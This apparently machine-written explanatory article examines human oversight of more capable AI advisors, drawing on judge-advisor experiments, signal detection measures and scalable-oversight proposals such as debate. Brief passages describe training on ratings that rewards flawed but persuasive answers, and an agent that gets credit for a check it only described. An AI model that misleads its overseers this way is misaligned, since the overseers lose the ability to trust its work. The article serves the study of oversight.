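# What makes a good human overseer of a more capable AI advisor

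## The overseer's task and the experiments used to study it

An overseer of an AI system is a person who must accept, reject, grade or act on what the system produces. Developers pay overseers to score a model's answers and then use the scores in training. A doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis, or a manager who reads a forecast, oversees an AI system in a looser sense. The work is fairly straightforward when the overseer knows the subject better than the system does. It becomes harder when the system knows more, because the overseer must judge answers they could not have produced. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied a similar task in experiments where one person revises a judgment after hearing another's. Much of the evidence about good overseers comes from those experiments and from newer ones in which an AI gives the advice.

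*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, meaning language models with tools such as web search and a programming environment, on fifty unpublished physics research problems. One problem asks for the Page time of a black hole in a model spacetime, which is roughly when the entropy of its radiation stops growing. A human solver would find a paper that treats a similar setup in five dimensions, rework the equations for four, and write a program that solves them without failing at the end points. One of that paper's authors needed about a day. Suppose a physicist from another specialty has to approve or reject an agent's answer, which is a single number with some working attached. This physicist could not have produced the answer and cannot quickly redo it. The best agent got 49 of the 50 problems right, so approving its answer would usually be correct, but the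 one wrong answer may look no different from the others.

An overseer can also err by rejecting a sound answer. After their final runs, Chandra and colleagues discovered that two of their fifty questions had not fully specified their conventions, so an agent could defensibly reach a different number. Their grading key allows for the conventions the agents chose, but a grader who held to a single reference answer could have rejected sound work. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues asked faculty and graduate researchers to review apparent model errors on physics benchmark problems from their own subfields. On three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises and examinations, the reviewers traced 148 of 152 apparent errors to a faulty question, reference solution or grader, and only four to the model. One scoring program gave no credit for a rope tension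 of P/(3√6) because its key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Most of these graders were programs, so the figures do not measure how well human raters do. The reviewers also looked only at questions where the grader had rejected every attempt, so they could not find bad answers that a grader had accepted.

What makes a good overseer depends on the role. A rater (or evaluator) gives verdicts that developers use to train or test an AI system, and usually doesn't act on the answers. A referee hears AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and names a winner. A decision maker takes advice from the system, acts, and bears the consequences. In all three roles, the overseer wants to end up with the best available answer and to catch the advisor's errors, but these aims can conflict. Someone who approved all fifty physics answers would finish with 98% of them right, far better than any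 physicist could do alone, but would catch no errors. A decision maker might be content with that result, but it would make a rater useless, because identical verdicts wouldn't show developers which answers are better.

### Human ratings and scalable oversight

Developers use these verdicts to train AI systems. They ask people many questions about which of a model's outputs is better, fit a second model that predicts the answers, and then adjust the original system until its outputs score well on those predictions. They collect new ratings as the system learns to do new things. This procedure optimizes for approval, which matches quality if raters can tell sound work from unsound work. If they can't, a flawed derivation and a correct one earn the same score, and training favors the flawed one where it reads better. Irving and Askell (2019) pointed out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*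 that this requires no intent to deceive, because a system trained on human answers might have "no notion of truth separate from what answers humans say are best".

Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, gave several reasons why people's answers go wrong. People have biases, and they may lack the knowledge a question requires. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, takes knowledge of both medicine and law. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, need more computation than anyone can do in their head. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, focus on a different failure, in which the evaluator is mistaken about what the AI did. For instance, a rater might believe that an agent had run a numerical check when it had only described one, and might reward it for the check. Lang and Forré propose modeling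 the evaluator's beliefs so that developers can better infer the evaluator's values from the feedback. Their proposal is preliminary, and part of their analysis concerns cases where the feedback remains ambiguous even with such a model. The proposal also takes the evaluator as given, but it is compatible with finding better evaluators.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a stronger AI system. In one such method, debate, two AI systems propose different answers to a question and argue about them, and a human judge reads the transcript and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Only one debater can win, and researchers hope that honesty is the best way to win. In Irving and Askell's example, the question is where to go on vacation, and one debater proposes Alaska while the other proposes Bali. The Alaska debater objects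 that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the Alaska debater has no answer. The judge can follow both points even if they might not have thought of either.

Debate's appeal and its weakness both come from its reliance on the judge. Irving and Askell described debate as an amplifier. A judge who gives up a bias when someone points it out will reach better verdicts than they could alone, but one who welcomes arguments that appeal to the bias will teach the debaters to supply them. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only above some threshold of judge ability, though they called this just an intuition and said the threshold might vary widely between questions.

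Irving and Askell asked how skilled people are at judging by default, and whether good judges can be identified, preferably without already knowing the right answers. They also asked whether the ability carries over from one subject to another and whether training improves it. Their model was the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateurs who forecast world events better than their peers and many professionals, and who kept it up for years. These "superforecasters" improved with practice, and even brief training in probability still helped ordinary forecasters a year or more later. Irving and Askell hoped that a similar program might find or train "superjudges". They did not assume that superjudges would be subject experts, noting that expertise often fails to transfer between fields and that there is some evidence that expert political forecasters do worse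 than non-experts.

Testing debate requires questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not. It also requires skilled debaters, since an honest debater's win over a clumsy liar shows little about the judge. Language models in 2019 could not hold such a debate, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play all the roles, and they tried a few debates informally. In one, on a question from theoretical computer science, the lay judge sided with the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater, who did not know what the judge was thinking, never cleared it up. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout the next debate. One informal debate is weak evidence, but it suggests that a judge's performance depends partly on what the procedure allows the judge to do.

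### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists already had a controlled way to study decisions in which one person decides and another only gives advice. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced it in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* because research on groups mostly dealt with equal partners who decide together, while research on individuals left other people out. Much real advice fits neither description. Their example is an editor who hears several reviewers' opinions of a manuscript and alone decides whether to publish it. In the experiments, the judge is the person who makes the final judgment, and the advisor is the source whose opinion the judge hears.

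*The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) describes a typical session. The judge first works alone and records an initial estimate of, say, the distance between two cities. The advisor answers the same question separately. The experimenter then shows the advisor's answer to the judge, who gives a final estimate, which can be the initial estimate, the advisor's answer or any other value. The pair usually works through a series of such questions. Sniezek and Buckley used real people as advisors and allowed them no contact with the judges beyond their written advice. Keeping the two apart is meant to isolate the effect of the advice from the effects of charm, rank or persistence.

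Some experiments use choices instead of numbers. Chang (2014), in *Is It Best to Have It All*, distinguishes judgment tasks, where the judge estimates a quantity such as a product's sales, from choice tasks, where the judge picks from a list of options. With choices, researchers usually count how often the final answer matches the advice. That is a coarse measure unless there are many questions, and a match may only mean that the judge would have picked the same option anyway. Numerical estimates allow a finer measure, the weight of advice:

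$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Suppose a judge first estimates 100 kilometers, hears an advisor say 160, and ends at 120. The judge has moved 20 kilometers out of a possible 60, so the weight of advice is 20/60, or 0.33. Staying at 100 would give 0, adopting 160 would give 1, and splitting the difference at 130 would give 0.5. Values outside that range are possible but uncommon. For example, a judge who reacted to the advice by dropping to 90 would score about −0.17. When the advice equals the initial estimate, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined, so it can't be used to study cases where judge and advisor agree from the start, including those where they make the same mistake. On average, judges move less than the advisor's accuracy warrants, a tendency known as egocentric discounting.

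A large literature has grown from this design. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, by Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, reviewed 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020 and found two distinct streams, laboratory experiments and observational research inside organizations. The experiments offer more control, but they differ from AI oversight in ways that affect what anyone can conclude from them.

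The advisor in laboratory experiments is usually about as able as the judge, and is often another participant. An AI system may be far more able, and a judge who gives his or her own opinion half the weight, which would be sensible with an equal, may then be making a mistake. Laboratory advisors are also mostly honest and have no stake in being believed, whereas training on human ratings rewards an AI system for answers that people approve of. The advice in these experiments is typically a bare number. Treffenstädt notes that in many studies the "advisor" is only a series of computer-generated figures or answers left over from an earlier experiment. A language model also gives reasons, often at length, which the overseer can check but which can also be misleading.

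The formula also needs an initial estimate, and the physicist asked to approve a Page time has none, so it cannot be applied. The closest laboratory case is a judge who has almost no information except what the advisors provide, and Sniezek and Buckley found that such judges could become overconfident in their decisions. Human advice also carries social obligations. Treffenstädt reports a suggestion by the psychologists Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer that judges take at least a token amount of advice because an advisor they ignored might stop offering any. If so, some of the weight people give to human advice is politeness, and there is less reason to expect that politeness when the advisor is a machine.

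### Weight, accuracy and discrimination

Studies of advice report several outcomes that are easy to confuse. The weight of advice measures how far people move toward the advice, not whether moving made them more accurate. The judge who went from 100 to 120 kilometers after hearing 160 has a weight of 0.33 regardless of the true distance. If the true distance is 150, the judge's error shrinks from 50 kilometers to 30. If it is 105, the error grows from 5 to 15.

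Gain in accuracy is the improvement from a person's initial answer to their final one, and it is what a decision maker mostly cares about. But it depends heavily on how good the advisor is, and a person can gain a great deal from an excellent advisor without any skill at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. This skill is called discrimination. It differs from response bias, which is a person's general readiness to accept or reject advice whether or not it is correct.

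In an invented example, an AI system answers ten questions, eight of them correctly, and the overseers could not have answered any of the questions without help. One overseer accepts all ten answers. Another rejects both wrong answers but also rejects two of the right ones.

| | Accepts everything | Rejects four answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Correct answers obtained | 8 | 6 |
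| Right answers accepted | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The overseer who accepts everything relies on the advice more and ends up with more correct answers, but shows no discrimination, because they treat right and wrong answers the same way. The overseer who rejects four accepts 75% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. Accepting everything is better when a missing answer is as bad as a wrong one, but the overseer who rejects four is much more useful when a wrong answer could injure someone or when the verdicts will be used in training. Someone who accepted six answers at random would show the same overall reliance as the second overseer but, on average, no discrimination.

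An experimenter can measure discrimination only if the advice is sometimes wrong and the questions have known answers. This is easy to arrange with computer-generated advisors, because the experimenter decides which answers to corrupt. It is harder with research-level physics, where a question can leave a convention unspecified without anyone noticing until the answers have been collected.

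## When a weaker judge can improve on a stronger advisor

A judge who is less accurate than an advisor can still improve on the advice, provided the two make different mistakes. Suppose a judge and an advisor each estimate the distance between two cities. Neither is biased, which means that over many questions their errors average out to zero. The variance of such an estimate is its average squared error, so a lower variance means a more accurate person. Write $\sigma_J^2$ for the judge's variance and $\sigma_A^2$ for the advisor's. The judge puts a weight $w$ on the advice and $1-w$ on their own estimate, so $w$ is the weight of advice defined earlier. If the errors are independent, the final estimate has the variance

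$$(1-w)^2\sigma_J^2 + w^2\sigma_A^2$$

The first term shrinks as $w$ rises and the second grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight at which their sum is smallest:

$$w = \frac{\sigma_J^2}{\sigma_J^2+\sigma_A^2}$$

The best weight on the advice is therefore the judge's share of the total variance. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of research on merging forecasts, credits the method to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger.

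Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, give an example in which the judge's variance is 3 and the advisor's is 1, so the advice should get 75% of the weight. The final estimate then has a variance of 0.75, which is 25% lower than the advisor's, even though the judge is much less accurate than the advisor.

The gain shrinks quickly as the gap in accuracy widens. If the judge's variance is ten times the advisor's, the advice should get 91% of the weight, and the final variance is only 9% below the advisor's. If the judge's variance is a hundred times the advisor's, the figures are 99% and 1%. In general, the best weight for the judge's own estimate equals the fraction by which including it reduces the advisor's variance.

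### Errors that judge and advisor share

These gains depend on the judge and advisor making independent errors, which is doubtful when the advisor is an AI system. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgments may be correlated because both rest on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions. If a judge and an AI system both learned a distance from the same faulty map, combining their estimates won't remove the map's error.

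Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two sets of errors. The variance of the final estimate gains a third term, $2\rho w(1-w)\sigma_J\sigma_A$, and the best weight on the judge's own estimate becomes

$$1-w = \frac{\sigma_A^2-\rho\,\sigma_J\sigma_A}{\sigma_J^2+\sigma_A^2-2\rho\,\sigma_J\sigma_A}$$

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two estimates, which is positive, so the sign of the expression depends on the numerator. The numerator reaches zero when $\rho = \sigma_A/\sigma_J$, the ratio of the advisor's standard deviation to the judge's. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and gives the typical size of an error. At that correlation the judge should adopt the advice unchanged. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) proves the general version, that a blend of two unbiased forecasts beats both only if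 their correlation is below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger.

A better advisor makes this condition harder to meet. When the judge's variance is three times the advisor's, the judge's opinion deserves positive weight only if the correlation is below 0.58. The limit falls to 0.32 at a ratio of ten to one and 0.10 at a hundred to one. Even a correlation below the limit makes the judge's opinion much less useful. At ten to one, a correlation of 0.2 reduces the weight the judge's estimate deserves from 9% to about 4%, and the gain over the advisor from 9% to 1.4%.

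When the correlation is above the limit, the best weight on the judge's estimate is negative. The judge then tends to err in the same direction as the advisor, but by more, so the best final estimate lies slightly beyond the advice, on the side away from the judge's first guess. Few judges would know the correlation precisely enough to use this. In practice, a judge who shares most of the advisor's sources and is much less accurate should adopt the advice unless they have a specific reason to doubt it.

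### Averaging, choosing and misjudging the gap

Most judges know neither the variances nor the correlation, so Soll and Larrick (2009) compared two strategies that need less information: averaging the two estimates, and choosing whichever seems better. In their PAR model, the comparison depends on three quantities. P is the probability that the judge correctly identifies the more accurate person, A is the difference in accuracy between the two people, and R is redundancy, the degree to which their estimates contain the same information.

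Averaging did better than Soll and Larrick had expected. The basic reason, according to *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds*, is that independent errors are more likely to bracket the truth. When one estimate is too high and the other too low, averaging cancels part of each error. Choosing one estimate works better when the difference in ability is large and easy to see. Its advantage grows if judge and advisor share a bias, because averaging cannot cancel errors in the same direction.

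If the judge's and advisor's estimates are independent and unbiased, their simple average has a variance of $(\sigma_J^2+\sigma_A^2)/4$. If the judge's variance is 3 and the advisor's is 1, the average has a variance of 1, the same as the advisor's estimate alone. When the ratio is below three, averaging is more accurate than always picking the advisor. Above three, always picking the advisor is more accurate, but a judge who sometimes picks their own estimate may still do worse than the average. At five to one, the average has a variance of 1.5, while the judge gets 1 by picking the advisor and 5 by picking themselves, so they have to pick the advisor at least 87.5% of the time to match the average. At ten to one, they have to pick the advisor about 81% of the time.

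Weighting is better than both if the judge knows the ability gap, but judges have to estimate it. Bednarik and Schultze modeled this by multiplying the true ratio of abilities by an error factor. When the advisor is much better, underrating oneself does less harm than overrating oneself. Suppose the judge's variance is 10 and the advisor's is 1, and the judge overrates their own relative ability threefold. This judge believes the advisor is only about 3.3 times as accurate and gives the advice 77% of the weight instead of 91%. The final variance is 1.12, which is 12% worse than the advice alone. A judge who underrates themselves threefold gives the advice 97% of the weight and still finishes 5% better than the advisor.

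The same formula implies that the judge does worse than the advisor if they give their own estimate more than twice its ideal weight. At ten to one, the ideal weight is 9%, so the limit is 18%. At a hundred to one, the limit is 2%. Egocentric discounting pushes judges past these limits.

Bednarik and Schultze found that weighting the judge's and advisor's estimates by ability, even imperfectly, beats averaging them across a wide range of ability gaps and misjudgments of those gaps. Its advantage over choosing one estimate is larger. Averaging is better when the gap is small and hard to detect, and choosing is better when the advisor is far ahead and the judge recognizes this but underestimates the gap. Their model assumes independent, unbiased errors, which they call a bold assumption, so it probably overstates the performance of a judge who draws on the same sources as the advisor.

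### When overriding the advice helps

An overseer who approves or rejects an answer cannot move it part of the way, so the weight of advice no longer applies. For a yes/no question there is an equally simple rule. Let $a$ be the AI system's accuracy, $H$ the rate at which the overseer overrides wrong advice, and $F$ the rate at which they override right advice. Overriding a wrong answer to a yes/no question always produces the right one, so the overseer's final accuracy is

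$$a(1-F) + (1-a)H$$

This is higher than $a$ only if the errors the overseer fixes outnumber those they introduce, which means that $(1-a)H$ has to exceed $aF$. Rearranged, the condition is

$$\frac{H}{F} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

If the AI system is right 75% of the time, the overseer has to be three times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. At 90% the threshold is 9, and at 99% it is 99. For the physics agent that solved 49 of 50 problems, it is 49. A physicist who rejected 2% of that agent's right answers would have to catch 98% of its wrong ones, and replace each with the right answer, to break even. But a physicist who rejects a wrong Page time still doesn't know the correct one.

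The threshold falls when a missed error does more harm than a needless override. If the harms are $C_{miss}$ and $C_{override}$, overriding is worthwhile when

$$\frac{H}{F} > \frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{C_{override}}{C_{miss}}$$

Suppose an AI system reads scans with 99% accuracy, and a missed error is ten times as harmful as a needless override. The threshold drops from 99 to 9.9. If a missed error is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 1, and an overseer with any ability to tell right from wrong advice improves on accepting everything. If the ratio is higher still, rejecting every answer would be better than accepting every answer, though either policy makes the AI system pointless. The harm of a needless override depends on what an override involves. If it only sends the case to a second reader, it may take a few minutes, and the overseer can raise many false alarms and still improve on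 accepting everything.

### Separating discrimination from response bias

How often people follow advice is a poor measure of how accurate their final decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI system is right two thirds of the time and a person follows it two thirds of the time. The person's final accuracy is 100% if they override exactly the wrong answers, and 33.3% if they override only right ones.

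Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two abilities involved. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Here the signal is a wrong answer, $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ is the false-alarm rate. The theory assumes that each answer gives the overseer some impression of wrongness, that wrong answers give a stronger impression on average, and that the overseer overrides whenever the impression passes a cutoff. Discrimination, written $d'$, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make. Response bias, written $c$, is the position of the cutoff:

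$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H)+\Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For an overseer who overrides 45% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, the positions are −0.13 and −1.64, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.5 and a $c$ of about 0.9. A $d'$ of zero means the overseer overrides right and wrong answers equally often. A positive $c$ means the overseer is reluctant to override, and a negative $c$ means they override readily. Some researchers count accepting right advice as the hit, which leaves $d'$ unchanged and reverses the sign of $c$.

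An overseer with these rates overrides wrong answers nine times as often as right ones. The table shows how this overseer performs with different AI systems. The last column gives the $d'$ an overseer would need to break even while catching half of the system's errors.

| AI accuracy | Threshold for H/F | Accuracy after this overseer's overrides | d′ needed to catch half the errors and break even |
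|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 82.5% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 9 | 90.0% | 1.6 |
| 99% | 99 | 94.5% | 2.6 |

The same skill adds 7.5 points to the weakest system, nothing to the middle one, and takes 4.5 points from the best.

Moving the cutoff can partly fix this. With the 90% system, the overseer would do best with a stricter cutoff, overriding about 1.4% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, for an accuracy of 91.2%. With the 99% system, the best cutoff is so strict that they would catch only about 1% of the errors. A person with a $d'$ of 1.5 can avoid doing harm there by accepting nearly every answer, but even the best cutoff would improve accuracy by a negligible amount.

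*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a cutoff too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. It also notes that short tests contain few errors, so people often catch all or none of them, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is infinite at 0 and 1. The usual correction adds one half to each count. In the earlier invented example, where two of ten answers were wrong, this gives a $d'$ of about 1.6 to the overseer who rejected both wrong answers and two right ones, but it also gives 0.6 to the overseer who accepted everything and so showed no discrimination. Scores from so few errors are close to meaningless, and the paper advises estimating $d'$ across several test items.

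*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction without assuming bell curves. It compares people with a rational decision maker who faces the same task, and it identifies two sources of loss. People may follow the AI too much or too little overall, or they may fail to distinguish the cases where they should follow it from those where they shouldn't. The first loss is easier to fix, since an employer could announce how accurate the system is and tell people to accept more or less of its advice. Fixing the second requires the overseer to learn something about the particular case.

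In practice, people appear to discriminate poorly between right and wrong advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analyzed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, mainly to compare advice with independent voting. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, people switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong, which corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.4. People also switched too rarely, given that the AI was right in roughly three fifths of these disagreements. In a dataset of hotel reviews, some of them fake, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so accepting more advice would have helped a lot.

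### An experiment with used-car prices

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing people more of an AI system's workings helps them catch its errors in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They recruited 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or evaluating used cars but were not professionals. Each participant decided whether the cars in 16 listings were reasonably priced or overpriced. Three independent automotive experts set the right answers. The advice came from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, and the researchers chose the listings so that it was right on exactly 75% of them.

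All four groups of participants saw the model's overall verdict. One group saw only that. Another also saw two verdicts from the model, one based on the photographs and one on the technical specifications. A third saw short written explanations with the overall verdict, and the fourth saw both the extra verdicts and the explanations. Because there were only two possible answers, overriding wrong advice always gave the right one, so the formula for final accuracy applies directly.

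Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, or 30.5% in total. Their accuracy was therefore 75 − 20.8 + 9.7, or 63.9%, which is 11 points lower than if they had accepted all the advice. They overrode 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice. The ratio of these rates is 1.4, less than half of the 3 they needed to break even.

The extra information did raise accuracy. The $d'$ values in the table follow from each group's pooled rates.

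| What participants saw | Overrode right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Final accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 32% | 44% | 61.8% | 0.31 |
| Overall, photo and specification verdicts | 28% | 36% | 63.1% | 0.24 |
| Overall verdict with an explanation | 28% | 40% | 63.9% | 0.33 |
| All three verdicts with explanations | 23% | 35% | 66.9% | 0.38 |

The last group overrode less of the right advice than the first group did, and also less of the wrong advice. Its $d'$ was barely higher, but its $c$ was about 0.6, compared with about 0.3 in the first group. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the richer displays made people follow the advice more often without helping them tell when it was wrong. Accuracy improved because the advice was usually right. With 60 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small improvement in discrimination, but probably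 not a large one.

Showing the separate verdicts changed how people responded to the advice only when the verdicts agreed. On those listings, it raised acceptance of right advice from 71% to 80%, but it also cut the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25%. Agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% whether the verdicts agreed or not. Both verdicts came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. This is the problem of correlated errors again, but here participants may have thought the two correlated opinions were independent.

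Participants received no feedback, so they could not learn whether agreeing with the advice helped them. Every group also received advice, so their accuracy without it is unknown. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) nonetheless reports a similar pattern in another task, where people who read a language model's explanations often agreed with right predictions and recovered least often from wrong ones. The differences between the forms of support it tested were not statistically significant.

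### Evidence across many experiments

A single experiment's result might be due to an unfamiliar task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

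The result depended heavily on which of the two was stronger. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone. Under the optimal weighting formula, however, a weaker partner with independent errors can add the same amount whether it is the person or the machine. The most likely reason for the asymmetry in the results is that people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

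One of the pooled studies shows the contrast between two tasks that had the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate. In judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people alone scored 55% and people with AI scored 69%. In classifying bird images, people alone scored 81% and people with AI scored 90%. To reach 90%, the participants must have answered correctly on at least 63% of the images that the AI got wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. This is a hypothesis, and the two tasks differ in other ways. For example, people might see right away that the AI has misclassified a bird, while a fake review gives them little to check.

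The 2024 analysis mostly covers older systems that classify or predict. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) synthesize experiments with generative AI. They used AI agents to find and code the studies, and by October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes because most experiments never tested the AI alone, so they can't show whether people improve on it.

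Results vary widely between experiments in both syntheses, so the averages do not predict what will happen in a given workplace. The experiments may also understate what people can learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most gave participants no feedback on outcomes. Those that did showed somewhat better results from people and AI working together, but the difference is tentative and does not establish that feedback was the cause. If feedback was the cause, some of the poor discrimination in these experiments reflects a lack of practice.

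Better AI systems will make discrimination matter more. If a system answers 10,000 yes/no questions and gets 100 wrong, a skeptic who overrides one answer in ten at random fixes about 10 errors and creates about 990. Someone who trusts the system completely leaves all 100 errors. An overseer who catches half of the errors and overrides one right answer in a thousand ends up with about 60 errors, and has a $d'$ of about 3.1, roughly eight times that of the best group in the used-car experiment. Becoming more skeptical or more trusting only moves the cutoff, so neither change would give the first two overseers the third's discrimination.

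## How people discount advice, and what changes when it comes from an AI

In most judge-advisor experiments, the judge and advisor are about equally able, so the judge should usually move halfway toward the advice, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Judges seldom move that far. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) puts the usual average at 0.2 to 0.3, citing studies from 1997 to 2009. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42).

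Even 0.39 may be too high, because tests for publication bias suggested that some studies with low weights are missing from the record. The same tendency appears outside advice experiments. In *Social information use and social information waste*, Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021) reviewed five kinds of task in which people can learn from others, and found 45 studies in which people gave others' information too little weight and four in which they gave it too much. Paying participants for accuracy tends to shrink the effect without removing it.

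The average describes few experiments well. Bailey and colleagues attributed less than 1% of the variation in their data to sampling error. About 57% came from differences between conditions within the same study and 43% from differences between studies. The type of question explains some of this variation. When judges had no sign of whether the advisor was good or bad, they gave the advice a weight of about 0.35 on questions with one correct answer, such as a distance, and 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones, such as a stock forecast. Information about the advisor's quality mattered more than any other feature Bailey and colleagues could test.

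### Declining, adopting and compromising

The average also combines different kinds of behavior. Soll and Larrick noticed that weights tend to cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. Suppose that four judges out of ten ignore the advice, one adopts it and five move halfway toward it. Their average weight is 0.35, the same as for ten judges who each move 35% of the way.

Himmelstein and Budescu separate these cases with what they call a dual hurdle model. In the first stage, the judge declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise. Only a judge who compromises reaches the second stage, which determines how far to move. If $\eta_1$ is the probability of declining, $\eta_2$ the probability of adopting, and $\mu$ the average weight among those who compromise, then

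$$\text{average weight} = \eta_2 + (1-\eta_1-\eta_2)\,\mu$$

For the ten judges above, this is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.35. The model fits a separate regression to each stage, so a researcher can see whether a factor such as the advisor's competence affects the decision to use the advice, the size of the adjustment, or both.

Himmelstein and Budescu applied the model to an earlier experiment on distances between European capitals, in which judges discounted advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it. Judges mostly neglected close advice by declining it at the first stage. The general preference for their own estimates arose at the second stage, among judges who compromised. Declining close advice sacrifices little accuracy. A judge who estimates 100 kilometers and ignores an advisor's estimate of 104 loses at most 4 kilometers of accuracy, but the formula gives the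 advice a weight of 0, the same as if the judge had ignored an estimate of 160.

Helmer, Ventura and colleagues used the same model in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (2026), a meta-analysis of more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But the mix varied greatly between studies and between people, and in some studies participants declined advice more often than they compromised. For an overseer who can only approve or reject an answer, only the first stage matters, and the average weight given to advice is a poor guide to it.

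### Explanations for discounting

The psychologist Ilan Yaniv proposed that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the advisor's. For example, someone who estimates a distance at 100 kilometers may remember driving the route, but not know why the advisor said 160. This explanation fits the finding that people take more advice when a question is hard or they know little about it. However, Morin and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers showed participants someone else's opinion and falsely told them it was one they had given themselves. Participants gave that opinion too much weight even though they had no access to the reasons behind it.

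A second explanation is that people think they have better judgment than their advisors. Discounting advice is consistent with that belief, and people who hold it may even treat disagreement as evidence that the advisor is unreliable. But it is hard to explain why so many people would believe this about topics on which neither they nor the advisor has any expertise.

Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, tested whether people give their own estimates extra weight because they know the reasons behind them or because they believe they are better judges. Participants estimated how many points per game basketball teams scored, using other statistics about the teams. Some combined estimates from two other people and tended to average them. Others revised their own estimates after hearing an advisor's, and often ignored the advice,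 even though both groups received identical feedback about past accuracy. Soll and Mannes concluded that neither explanation adequately accounted for the extra weight people gave their own estimates.

Anchoring, in which the first number a person thinks of pulls later estimates toward it, doesn't seem to explain why people discount advice. Participants still discount advice when they do unrelated numerical tasks between their first and final estimates, which should weaken the anchor. A general reluctance to change one's mind doesn't explain it either, since participants in these experiments make efficient use of new evidence that doesn't come from other people.

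The effort of producing an estimate may not explain why people favor their own. The best evidence for this comes from a task with two urns that contain different mixtures of colored balls. The experimenter picks one urn, and participants take turns guessing which it is. Each participant sees one ball from the urn and hears the earlier guesses. Neither kind of information takes effort to produce, but participants still give too little weight to the guesses. Morin and colleagues conclude that no single cause explains all of these results.

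### Discounting as protection

These explanations all treat discounting as a mistake, but Jaquiery's *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context* argues that it may be a sensible habit for people whose advisors outside the laboratory are sometimes careless or hostile. He tested this with simulated agents that estimate a number, hear another agent's estimate and combine the two using a fixed weight. In each generation, 1,000 agents made 60 decisions each. The more accurate agents left more offspring, which inherited their weights with occasional small changes.

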